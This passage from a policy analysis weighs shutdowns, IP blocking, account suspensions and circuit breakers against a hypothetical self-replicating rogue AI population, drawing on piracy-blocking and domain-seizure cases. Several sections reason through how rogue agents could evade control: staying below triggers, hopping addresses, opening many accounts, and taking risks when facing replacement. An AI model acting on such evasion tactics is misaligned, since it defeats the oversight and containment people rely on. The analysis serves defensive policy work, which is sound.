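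Kapoor and Narayanan develop the point in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which mainly argues against nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A defence that relies on one chokepoint fails everywhere when somebody gets around it, while many separate defences are unlikely to fail together.

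Kapoor and Narayanan point to computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage, but governments did not respond by restricting computers or the internet. Companies paid outsiders to report security flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and repaired software faster. This is probably the closest precedent for a population of rogue AI copies, because no copy can take over a repaired device, whether or not anyone has identified the copies. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan want the same protection extended to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses.

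Worms, however, did not earn money, and they did not rewrite themselves when a defence worked. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transition was painful, that teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the harm. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. Many cheap devices may never receive repairs. Resilience would leave fewer systems open to a rogue population, but it could hardly be built quickly after one appeared.

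The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI is not a normal technology because its abilities emerge unpredictably and surprise even its developers. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right about jobs but thinks AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. If either critic is right, past computer worms are a poor guide to how much damage resilience can absorb.

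### What would change their minds

Access Now and the Internet Society oppose internet shutdowns on principle, so no evidence would persuade them to accept one. Their documents don't address a mass suspension of suspicious accounts, which the two groups might judge differently.

Under Kapoor and Narayanan's standard, enough evidence could justify a drastic measure. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be, and it must be stronger still if a milder alternative exists. A mass suspension ordered by emergency decree based on a forecast would have all three. It would be easier to defend if independent investigators had confirmed that copies of a rogue AI were supporting themselves and doing damage,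 and if legislators had already decided who could order a suspension and when it would lapse.

The remaining question is whether milder measures had failed, which investigators could measure. If copies doubled every three days, targeted removals would have to eliminate about a fifth of the population every day just to keep it level. If removals stayed below that rate despite full cooperation from cloud and payment companies, that would be good evidence that narrow measures were not enough. However, the population would keep growing while investigators gathered this evidence. If they removed only a tenth of the copies each day, there would be about fourteen times as many after three weeks as at the start.

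## The case for making shutdowns cheaper in advance

Those who favour early action and those who favour narrow measures disagree about whether to accept the harm that a shutdown does to bystanders, but both mostly treat that harm as fixed. A third group wants to reduce it before anyone needs a shutdown. For example, a hospital loses much less when its data centre closes if it can work for a week from its own copy of its records, but someone has to set up that copy beforehand.

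By lowering the cost of a shutdown, preparation would also justify acting on less probable warnings. The earlier calculation assumed that the harm was a thousand times the cost of the measure and that the measure raised the chance of removal by 20 percentage points. On those assumptions, officials should act on any warning with a probability above 0.5 per cent. Halving the cost lowers that threshold to 0.25 per cent. A less costly shutdown would also pass Gruetzemacher's test for harsher measures sooner, while the population was smaller.

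### Food, medicines and power

Gruetzemacher uses the term "resilience to containment measures" for society's ability to withstand the shutdown itself, while Kapoor and Narayanan use "resilience" to mean protecting people from the AI. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders who know a shutdown would do manageable harm are more likely to order one when it is necessary. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, not a finding from past emergencies. The argument also applies only to hostile systems, since the automatic stops he recommends for accidents don't need anyone's approval.

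His priorities are food, medicines and power. Supply chains depend on digital networks, so he expects a network shutdown lasting days to cause severe shortages. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. He also mentions medical supply chains, spare power capacity, and natural gas in cold places in winter. He calls such preparation politically tractable, but reports that no government has acted on the food research. The US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for national resilience, and he says the public cannot tell whether its plans would work if infrastructure failed nationwide.

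Jackson (2026), in the RAND Corporation paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core element of national AI strategy. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", that complicated, tightly linked systems will sometimes fail however good their safety devices are. If AI agents make such failures common, the countries that lose least to accidents may gain most from AI. In his illustration, a country that gets advanced AI late but bears 5 per cent lower costs from accidents eventually overtakes the leader. The result depends on his assumptions that costs are nearly as large as benefits and that neither changes over time.

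Jackson sets extreme scenarios aside, so he is not arguing for a greater readiness to shut things down. But many of the preparations are the same, and most of them work even if no one knows what caused an incident. That would be useful in the first days of a suspected rogue AI outbreak, when officials might not be able to tell it from a criminal attack or a software bug.

### Circuit breakers in markets and reactors

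Some systems already have emergency stops that people can use without causing too much harm. Gruetzemacher uses stock-market halts and automatic reactor shutdowns as models for AI circuit breakers.

In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The two shorter halts don't apply near the end of the day. Trading resumes without anyone having to prove the danger has passed, and a needless short halt delays trading by 15 minutes. The 7 per cent halt happened four times in March 2020.

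A poorly chosen trigger can make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Both triggers tripped on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule that week. The two levels were so close together that investors probably rushed to sell before the market closed.

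An emergency reactor shutdown, or scram, takes seconds, but restarting can take hours or days because operators first have to find the cause of the shutdown. When instruments show that power, pressure or another measurement has left its safe range, the system inserts control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. Designers usually require at least two independent sensors to agree, so that one faulty sensor can't stop the plant. At $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1 million of sales for each day it is off.

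The fuel also keeps producing heat after a scram, so the stop is safe only if the cooling continues. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a similar problem in chemical plants, where an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or toxic release it was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the order of shutdown in advance and often design the plant so that a loss of power or signal moves it to a safe state. Gruetzemacher wants AI circuit breakers to disconnect by default if they are compromised, but a fault in the breaker would then cut off everyone who depended on the system.

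For markets in which AI agents trade with one another, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tiered responses to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. The mildest response would charge particular agents more or limit how fast they can act, and the harshest would pause all non-essential agent activity until someone had classified the problem. With tiers, most false alarms would cause little disruption. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would add mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to give people time to step in.

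These proposals don't yet have agreed trigger levels, and *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Disconnecting systems from each other can end an accident, but a rogue AI population would still be there when they were reconnected.

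### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI adopted something like a circuit breaker for its own agents, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors examine a model's internal activity, written reasoning and tool use, and the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

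Under this rule, staff have to justify letting an agent continue, and they pause it if they are unsure. After the missed warning in late May, by contrast, the tests resumed. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, and Axios reports that the company's goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. OpenAI estimates in retrospect that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though the team would still have had to act on the alert.

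The rule is practical partly because it covers OpenAI's own training runs and tests, so a false alarm delays the company's research and harms almost no one else. Monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Customers can also be affected, because a separate system can stop their agents and may flag legitimate activity, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*.

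A bank or cloud company could adopt the same rule, but it would work badly with many alerts. In the invented example of ten million accounts, the loose cut-off flagged about 101,000. Nobody could check that many in half an hour, so the company would suspend nearly all of them by default. The rule suits an organisation that sees a few serious alerts a week and controls the machines involved, but it does nothing about a copy of the AI running on a stranger's computer.

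### Other ways to lower the price

Firms that hand work to agents can keep a way to do it without them. Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators retain manual methods or older systems, even though these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. He also suggests that people who let an agent manage their money keep a separate account it can't reach, so they can still pay their bills if something locks the main one. Backups also matter because stopping an agent doesn't repair what it has already done. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water, and the plants take days to recover after officials stop the agent.

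Data centres could make shutdowns more precise. Jackson points out that operators find it hard to distinguish one customer's misbehaving AI from everything else running in the building. If they could identify and shut off only that customer, the hospital in Colgan and colleagues' scenario would keep its records.

Restoring wrongly suspended accounts quickly could help bystanders almost as much as a stricter cut-off. In the same example, if appeals took 30 days, the 100,000 innocent users caught by the loose cut-off would lose 3 million days of access. If appeals took two days, they would lose 200,000 days, compared with 150,000 for the 5,000 users caught by the strict cut-off with 30-day appeals. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 100,000 appeals in two working days would take nearly 1,600 trained reviewers, and a company could hardly hire them after the emergency began.

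Rogue agents would appeal too. If reviewers mistakenly restored a tenth of the 900 rogue accounts caught by the loose cut-off, 190 would be open, including the 100 it missed, compared with 500 under the strict cut-off. The loose cut-off's advantage would shrink if the agents learned which appeals succeed. The section on wrongly suspended accounts covers how often platforms reverse suspensions on appeal.

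Compensation moves part of the loss from bystanders to whoever ordered the suspension, though it doesn't make the suspension any shorter. Paying $200 to each of the 100,000 innocent account holders would cost $20 million. Having to pay might make officials more careful, and compensation might make the public more willing to cooperate. Governments compensate farmers in animal-disease campaigns partly to get their cooperation. But no fund could cover a shutdown that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and money can't make up for a missed operation. Jackson expects conventional insurance and compensation to be affordable if AI's benefits far exceed its damage, and thinks the worse scenarios would need a different approach.

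Finally, officials can impose and lift a measure in stages, or set a date on which it lapses. After the June order against Anthropic's models, access returned in stages, and worldwide release followed on July 1 after the company had trained a filter to block the known way around its safeguards. As a model for time limits, US environmental law lets the regulator issue some emergency orders on its own authority for up to 60 days. Perez surveyed 40 sets of AI rules and found that none fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

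An expiry date is hard to reconcile with Gruetzemacher's rule of keeping measures in place until the threat is gone, because a copy could stay dormant until the date passed. Officials could renew the order if they had evidence that copies survived, but then bystanders could not count on the original date.

### Cost, overuse and opponents that learn

Preparation costs money now, and the emergency may never come. Firms may also hold back because their own precautions achieve little if their suppliers and customers take none. The usual reply is that most of these preparations would be useful even without a rogue AI. In September 2026, for example, a bloom of microscopic algae shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity, and a backup water supply would have helped. This is a good argument for food stocks and spare power, but a weaker one for tools that only stop rogue agents.

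Officials may also order shutdowns more often if each one does less harm. If preparation halved the harm from each shutdown but officials ordered three times as many, the total harm would rise by half. Access Now counted hundreds of internet shutdowns in 2025, which suggests that some governments already order them readily.

Defenders can reply that, so far, people stop dangerous systems too rarely. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. In aviation, pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of the unstable landing approaches they are supposed to abandon. These examples concern stops aimed at a single system or aircraft, so they are weak evidence about whether officials would overuse a measure that affects millions of people. Making narrow stops less disruptive seems safe enough, but making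 broad ones less disruptive would also require legal limits on who can order them and for how long.

A hostile system could study the triggers, as investors in China apparently did, and stay just below them. It might also set one off to cause an outage. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally stopped the plant. Monitors for bad behaviour also miss some of it. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials.

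Part of Gruetzemacher's answer is that a system planning to take control would be less likely to try if it expected people to order a shutdown. But he also notes that a system might take big risks if it expected its developer to replace it soon.

Fixed limits are a more promising answer because they don't depend on detecting misbehavior as it happens. A trading desk, for example, blocks any order above a set size before it reaches the market. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that only such limits, set in advance, can reduce the probability of an irreversible disaster, not monitoring. Its simulation supports this, but only because monitoring in the simulation cannot affect when disasters occur.

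A limit could help even if every rogue agent knew about it. If caps on spending and server rental forced the copies to double every six days instead of every three, their number would grow about 11-fold in three weeks instead of 128-fold. An agent could get around the caps by opening many accounts, so the caps would work only if companies also checked who was opening accounts.

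## Blocked addresses, seized domains and the sites caught with them

Courts, regulators and companies have blocked internet addresses and domain names to stop pirates, malware and a messaging app, and outsiders have counted the unrelated sites that went down as a result. Officials would probably try the same tools early against a rogue AI population, since internet providers can apply them within half an hour.

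### How strangers come to share an address

IPv4, the older and still dominant format for internet addresses, allows only about 4.3 billion of them. The registries that hand them out had exhausted their reserves by the early 2010s, so many websites and households share addresses.

Companies such as Cloudflare receive visitors' requests for thousands of websites at one IP address. Each request includes the name of the site the visitor wants, which Cloudflare uses to fetch the right page. An internet provider that blocks the address drops every request to it, whichever site the request is for.

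Many internet providers use carrier-grade NAT, equipment that puts hundreds or even thousands of customers behind one public IP address. If a website blocks that address because of one abusive visitor, it also shuts out the other customers, most of whom don't know they share it.

Domain names can also be shared. A domain's owner can create any number of subdomains, which are longer names that end in the same domain, and give them to strangers. If authorities take over the domain, every subdomain stops working.

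### Two seizures in the United States

On February 11, 2011, US agents seized mooo.com, a domain where the free service FreeDNS let people create subdomains. HuffPost's *U.S. Anti-Child Pornography Operation Accidentally Shuts Down 84,000 Sites* reports that visitors to the 84,000 subdomains saw a banner about the penalties for child pornography. Reason's *Web of Libel* says that only 10 of the sites were under suspicion. The authorities reversed the seizure after a day and a half, but the banners took another three days to disappear completely. The public accusation of a serious crime probably hurt the owners more than the lost traffic.

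A court order did not prevent the mistake. Prosecutors had prepared the seizure warrants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and nobody had to hear from the domain's owner first. Techdirt's *ICE Finally Admits It Totally Screwed Up* (2011) argued that a hearing with both sides present would have exposed the problem. Reason points out that the agents could also have asked the host to remove the ten sites. The seizure stopped those sites' domain names from working, but the machines hosting their files kept running, and the operators could register new names.

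Microsoft made a similar mistake in 2014. No-IP is a service that gives a fixed name to home computers and other devices whose addresses keep changing, and criminals were using its names to control malware. On June 30, Microsoft took control of 23 of the company's domains under a Nevada court order. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that Microsoft blamed the malware network for more than 7.4 million infections of Windows PCs. Lemos (2014), in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*, explains that Microsoft planned to filter out the malicious traffic and pass on the rest. But it had not notified No-IP, and the filtering failed. According to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover*, nearly 5 million names stopped working and 1.8 million customers' websites and devices became unreachable.

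Microsoft blamed a technical error. It returned the domains after two days, and the last users were back online after nearly a week. Techdirt's *After Microsoft Returns All Of No-IP's Seized Domains And Settles Lawsuit* quotes the settlement, in which Microsoft accepted that No-IP's parent company had not knowingly been involved with the malware. The seizure could interrupt the criminals' contact with infected PCs but did not remove the malware from them.

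### Russia and Telegram

In April 2018 a Russian court ordered a ban on the messaging app Telegram, which had refused to give the security services access to encrypted messages. When the regulator, Roskomnadzor, began enforcing the ban on April 16, it first told providers to block only Telegram's own IP addresses, according to Meduza's *Russia's federal censor blocks millions of IP addresses in crackdown on Telegram* (2018). Telegram moved to rented addresses in Amazon's and Google's clouds, and the regulator blocked those hundreds of thousands at a time. By April 17 it had blocked almost 16 million addresses. The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018) reported that the total was almost 18 million on April 26 and that the blocking had disrupted hundreds of unrelated services.

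*Russia takes heavy hand to internet to block messaging app* (Vasilyeva and Ebel, 2018) reports that the head of the regulator, Roskomnadzor, admitted that millions of the blocked addresses had nothing to do with Telegram. But Roskomnadzor denied that its blocks had caused the outages. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) lists services that failed after the crackdown began, including cinema ticket sales and a dentist's scanner, but Meduza says it could not verify the cause of each failure.

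Many users could still reach Telegram throughout the ban. bne IntelliNews' *Russian internet disrupted by war with Telegram, Facebook, Amazon and Google warned* (2018) describes how the app gave users a new cloud address each time they connected, which the regulator, Roskomnadzor, then tried to block. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020. This is probably the most relevant of the older cases, because a capable organisation ran Telegram and could rent addresses faster than officials could block them.

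### Spain's match-day blocks

Since February 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked addresses linked to pirated football streams during matches in LaLiga, Spain's top division. A Barcelona court authorised the blocks in December 2024. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, an earlier ruling let the league and the telecoms company Telefónica send providers weekly lists of pirate sites without notifying the court in advance.

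The best measurement comes from *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by OONI, a nonprofit that tracks internet censorship through tests volunteers run on their own connections. Its researchers used tests from January to June 2026 to find addresses that failed in Spain but worked from Germany, then checked which of 9.2 million domains used them. They found 554,507 domains affected at some point, through 7,441 blocked addresses. In a typical match window, they could detect only 4 to 20 blocked addresses, but blocking these affected more than 400,000 domains. The affected sites included the Australian Senate, several branches of Amnesty International and the messaging service WeChat.

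The damage depended heavily on how the hosting company assigned its addresses. One Squarespace address carried 18,592 of the domains. Amazon gives many customers addresses of their own, and 4,286 of its blocked addresses carried 11,647 domains, fewer than three each on average.

Cloudflare, which is fighting the blocks in court, paid for part of OONI's work, though OONI says the research was independent. The count also includes some of the pirate sites. OONI didn't measure how many people tried to visit the affected sites, and losing access to the Australian Senate's website for an hour matters little to most Spaniards. Volunteers test only some addresses, though, so the researchers probably missed many blocks.

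Xataka's *Un desarrollador español ha descubierto que su videojuego funciona perfectamente en España* describes the case of one bystander, the game developer Borja de la Osa. On 12 days between August 15 and September 6, 2026, providers blocked the address range his server uses, once for eight hours. He rented a server in Germany for €4 a month, and when the game gets no answer within five seconds, it connects to his original server through the German one. A pirate can get around a block the same way for the same price, and so could a rogue agent.

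LaLiga says the blocks are necessary to prevent losses of up to €700 million a year, according to *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (Camiña, 2026). The article quotes a comparison of the blocks to an electricity company knocking out a neighbourhood's transformer to stop one illegal hook-up. The league blames Cloudflare, accusing it of "knowingly protecting criminal organisations for profit". Cloudflare replies that it can't remove material it doesn't host, as Xataka On's *Spanish Soccer League Ordered ISPs to Block Access to Cloudflare* reports. Each side has a point, since pirates do benefit from sharing addresses with sites that nobody wants to block.

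The blocks have not ended the piracy. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Crisis* reports LaLiga's claim that it deactivated one pirate service, DuckVision, at the start of the campaign. But in May 2026 a court refused to fine the privacy service NordVPN for failing to block streams, accepting that the pirates' addresses changed too often for a permanent block, according to TechRadar's *LaLiga demands major VPNs be placed on the EU's piracy watch list*. The match-day blocks continue. Infobae's *El Tribunal Constitucional inadmite los recursos de amparo* (2026) reports that Spain's Constitutional Court declined to hear an appeal from RootedCON, a security association, in December 2026.

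### Italy's Piracy Shield

Since early 2024, copyright holders in Italy have entered IP addresses and domain names on a platform called Piracy Shield, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither the regulator, AGCOM, nor the providers check an entry first. In February 2024, one entry for a Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. That October, another entry cut off Google Drive and YouTube for several hours.

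AGCOM keeps the list secret, so Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute*, worked from a leaked copy and checked its entries against an Italian provider's lookup page. By June 2025 the platform had blocked 10,918 addresses, of which 98.6 per cent were still blocked. The researchers looked for other sites on the same addresses, inspected by hand those that responded, and found 510 live sites that had nothing to do with streaming, including those of a car mechanic, a nunnery and an accountant. Blocks on addresses caused 508 of these cases and blocks on domain names caused 2, which is good evidence that blocking a domain name is much more precise.

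The researchers also found signs that the pirates had moved. Of 6,630 blocked domain names that they could follow over time, 4,039 later pointed to at least one address that was not on the list. That is consistent with evasion but doesn't prove it, because ordinary sites change addresses too. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* describes some evidence in the platform's favour, a University of Padua study of internet traffic which indicates that piracy may have fallen. Blocks can reduce piracy without removing any pirates, because a pirate stream loses viewers whenever it moves. That effect would not apply to copies of a rogue AI, which have no viewers.

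### Sites lost per blocked address

Sommese and colleagues traced the 508 innocent sites caught by Italy's blocking to 131 addresses, or about four sites each. They found no innocent sites at most of the blocked addresses, so the average across the 10,766 addresses still blocked is roughly one site for every 21 addresses.

That is a minimum, because the researchers could not classify another 804 live sites. If about 45 per cent of these were innocent, the same share as among the classified sites, the total would rise to roughly 870, or one for every 12 addresses. Any innocent sites the scans missed would raise it further.

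By this measure the typical block does little collateral damage. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) similarly found that almost half of the addresses on security blocklists, some of which list machines caught trying to guess passwords, hosted only one domain. But the single Cloudflare entry of February 2024 cut off about 80 times as many sites as the whole Italian list was cutting off in June 2025. Nearly all the damage comes from a few heavily shared addresses, and officials could avoid most of it by refusing to block those.

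According to OONI, the EU's intellectual property office advises authorities who block pirated streams of live matches to exclude addresses known to serve many sites and to end each block when the match ends. A pirate or a rogue agent could evade such blocks by moving to an excluded address. Officials would then have to leave it alone, block the shared address anyway, or persuade the hosting company to remove that one customer.

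### Households behind one address

Counting websites leaves out the users at the other end of the connection. In *One IP address, many users* (2025), Vasilis Giotsas and Marwan Fayed of Cloudflare trained a classifier to recognise addresses that providers share among customers. They labelled more than 200,000 such addresses from public records and network tests, and compared their traffic with that of about 900,000 addresses that each served one subscriber.

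Websites that use Cloudflare rate-limited shared addresses three times as often as other addresses, slowing or refusing visitors who sent too many requests. Automated traffic didn't seem to justify the difference. The median share of requests that looked automated was almost the same, at 4.8 per cent for shared addresses and 4.7 per cent for others, and the average was lower for shared addresses, at 7 per cent against 13.1 per cent.

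The explanation is probably volume, since Giotsas (2025) reported in a talk that shared addresses send about 16 times as many requests as others. A limit of 100 requests a minute is generous for one household, but it allows each of 300 households sharing an address one request every three minutes. The figures describe addresses, so they don't show how often a given person is turned away.

Brazil, India and the United States have the most shared addresses, but the proportion of addresses that are shared is highest in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia. African providers also put more customers behind each shared address. North American and European organisations received the largest allocations of addresses decades ago, leaving fewer for regions that came online later. A worldwide blocklist of rogue agents' addresses would therefore harm people in poorer countries most, even if the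 agents were evenly spread.

Shared addresses matter for the cheap TV boxes that Anthropic's researchers tested. Suppose officials block 50,000 addresses of captured home devices, and a tenth of these are shared by 500 households each. The block would affect 2.5 million households to reach perhaps 50,000 devices. Hardly any websites would go down, so a count of lost sites would make the measure look harmless.

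### How long a mistake lasts

Mistakes are corrected fastest when a listing or block expires. SpamCop, which lists addresses that send spam, automatically drops an address about 24 hours after the last report. Spanish providers generally lift their blocks shortly after the match. Sommese and colleagues suggest that France's earlier sports blocks drew few complaints because each one ran for a set time.

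Italy relies on appeals instead. Piracy Shield at first had no procedure for unblocking. Since October 2024, an owner can ask AGCOM to lift a block, and AGCOM has up to five days to do so if the owner shows that nothing illegal is going on. But the owner first has to find out about the block, and the list of blocked addresses isn't public. In 2025 AGCOM opened a page where people can check one address at a time. A Portuguese hosting company noticed a problem only when it lost email contact with Italian customers, and it asked for a replacement address without ever learning why the old one had failed. Affected domains stayed affected for about 320 days on average.

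Some victims began using an address only after it was blocked. Pirates often use leased addresses, and when a lease ends, the next company inherits the block. With help from IPXO, a leasing marketplace, the researchers identified 250 blocked addresses that had since gone to different companies.

Duration can matter as much as the number of sites. The Italian blocks made 508 sites unreachable for 320 days each, a loss of about 160,000 site-days. If a Spanish match day makes 400,000 sites unreachable for six hours, the loss is 100,000 site-days, so two such days exceed the Italian total. But an outage of a few hours is easier to work around than one lasting most of a year, and the people affected know it will end.

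Automatic expiry suits an opponent that keeps moving, because blocking an address is useless once the opponent has left it. If officials kept every listed address blocked until the threat was gone, as Gruetzemacher's rule would require, they would be copying the Italian approach on a much larger scale.

### Agents that change address within minutes

A rogue agent could move faster than any of these targets. Suppose 1,000 copies each switch to a new address every ten minutes, and providers take 30 minutes to apply a block, as the Italian rules allow. By the time an address is blocked, the copy has been gone for at least 20 minutes. The copies use 144,000 addresses a day, so if each address stays blocked for a week, the list grows to about a million. Hardly any of those addresses would still be in use by a rogue agent, and almost all the harm from blocking them would fall on unrelated users.

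The calculation assumes that new addresses are easy to get. An agent has to either rent them, which takes money and sometimes an identity check, or take over other people's devices. Blocks could therefore slow a population of agents by making it spend more, even if they never caught a copy.

The model is also harder to move than its address. Copying 500 gigabytes of weights over a one-gigabit connection takes more than an hour. A large model would probably stay where it was and send its traffic through changing relays, much as Telegram did with its cloud addresses. Blocking the relays would leave the model running, but investigators who seized one might be able to trace the machine behind it. Small models of a few gigabytes, which fit on household devices, could move within minutes.

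The harm that blocking does to third parties depends heavily on the type of network blocked. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) studied Snowflake, a tool that routes people around censorship through volunteers' connections. It estimated that blocking home-broadband networks would affect under 10 per cent of domains, compared with over 80 per cent for hosting networks. Like the TV-box example, this measure leaves out the households.

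Officials would also have more trouble finding a rogue agent's addresses than a pirate's. Pirates have to advertise where their streams are, so a copyright holder can look them up. An agent needs no audience and can connect outward without a domain name, so officials would learn its address only from the services it contacts or from a machine they had captured. Name blocking, the precise option in Italy, would not work against an agent without a domain name.

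Address blocks seem most useful when copies depend on something that can't move quickly, such as a single server from which every new copy downloads its weights. Blocking that server for a few hours could allow time to seize it, and an automatic expiry would limit the harm to anyone who shared its address. When copies keep moving, a cloud company or bank does better to suspend the agent's account than to block its address, because a suspension holds wherever the agent connects from. To do this, the company or bank must be able to tell the agent's account from a person's.

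## Wrongly suspended accounts and who bears the error

Suspending an account cuts off one customer, while blocking a shared address can cut off hundreds. But when rogue accounts are rare, most suspended accounts will belong to innocent people, even if the detector is very accurate.

### Ten innocent accounts for each rogue one

Suppose a payment company has 100 million accounts and rogue AI agents run 10,000 of them, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The company's detector catches 95 per cent of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. If the company suspends every flagged account, it suspends 9,500 rogue accounts and about 100,000 legitimate ones (0.1 per cent of 99.99 million). Only 8.7 per cent of the suspended accounts are rogue.

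In general, let b be the base rate, d the share of rogue accounts that the detector catches, and f the share of legitimate accounts that it wrongly flags. The chance that a suspended account is rogue is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

When rogue accounts are rare, the share of suspensions that are correct depends mostly on how b, the proportion of accounts that are rogue, compares with f, the proportion of legitimate accounts wrongly flagged. In the example f is ten times b, so the company suspends about ten innocent accounts for every rogue one. Catching every rogue account would raise the share of correct suspensions only from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent. For half of the suspensions to be correct, the company would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 legitimate account in 10,500.

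Now suppose everyone appeals, and reviewers restore 90 per cent of the innocent accounts but also mistakenly restore 5 per cent of the rogue ones.

| | Rogue accounts | Legitimate accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Suspended | 9,500 | 99,990 |
| Restored on appeal | 475 | 89,991 |
| Still suspended | 9,025 | 9,999 |

The appeal gives nearly 90,000 people their accounts back. It also raises the number of rogue accounts still open from 500 to 975, which is about three days' growth if the copies double every three days. That looks like a good trade, although more than half of the accounts still suspended belong to innocent people.

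Early suspensions are the most likely to be wrong, because a rogue population is smallest at the start. If the company waited until 1 million accounts were rogue, about 91 per cent of the same detector's suspensions would be correct. But at the same growth rate the population would reach that size in only 20 days, and the detector would still suspend about 99,000 innocent people. Waiting makes each suspension more likely to be right but spares few bystanders, which is a point in favour of acting early.

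### US banks and their customers' agents

In October 2026 several US banks restricted nearly all AI agents after deciding they could not tell good ones from bad. Customers had begun giving their bank passwords to assistants such as Meta's Muse, which can pay bills and move money. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent with the customer's password looks to the bank exactly like the customer and leaves no separate record of what it did. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions. One executive told her the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gone rogue and got into the account.

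JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America, Charles Schwab and Morgan Stanley blocked or restricted outside AI agents. Wells Fargo still lets customers use them, but its terms, in effect since November 24, treat whatever an agent does as authorised by the customer. Citigroup, PNC and Citizens also changed their terms to hold customers responsible, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Despite the new terms, consumer-protection law might still cover some of the losses, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

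Customers of the banks that block agents lost a convenience and perhaps some interest. Their agents can generally still read balances through approved data services but can't pay bills or transfer money. Checking accounts pay roughly 0.1 per cent, while the alternatives an agent might choose pay 3.3 to 5 per cent, a difference of at least $160 a year on $5,000. Customers can still move the money by hand. People who use an agent because they find a banking website hard to use, such as some blind customers, probably lost more.

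It is unclear how many people have been affected by banks blocking AI agents. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), 37 per cent of heavy AI users said that AI was their main tool for managing their finances. But Schwab blocks agents from moving money 10 to 20 times a week, which its chief executive, Rick Wurster, called "not many" in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

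The benefit of blocking agents is also uncertain. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money through such access, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The banks can fairly answer that they can't wait for losses, because there is "no undo button on a wire transfer", as Wealth.com cofounder Danny Lohrfink says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*. They also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. National Law Review cites an estimate that banks could lose $47 billion a year if agents moved customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more.

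David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argued that the agents Mills described were mostly doing what customers had asked, and that this was "in no way" a cyberattack. Blaze Media (2026) quotes his advice that banks should "support user-directed agents". He cites American Express as an example to follow, because its authorised connection to Muse lets customers grant, limit and revoke the agent's access. But Sacks also calls read-only access a sensible first step and wants banks to be careful about letting an agent move money with the customer's password. He and the banks therefore disagree less about the present restrictions than about how quickly to replace them.

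Yang, in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, contrasts the largest banks with smaller ones that give agents access to accounts. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes accounts at the brokerage Robinhood that keep an agent's funds separate from the rest of the customer's money, limit what the agent can do and include a kill switch. Such an account limits the loss even if nobody can tell whether the agent has gone rogue.

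### Michigan's fraud accusations

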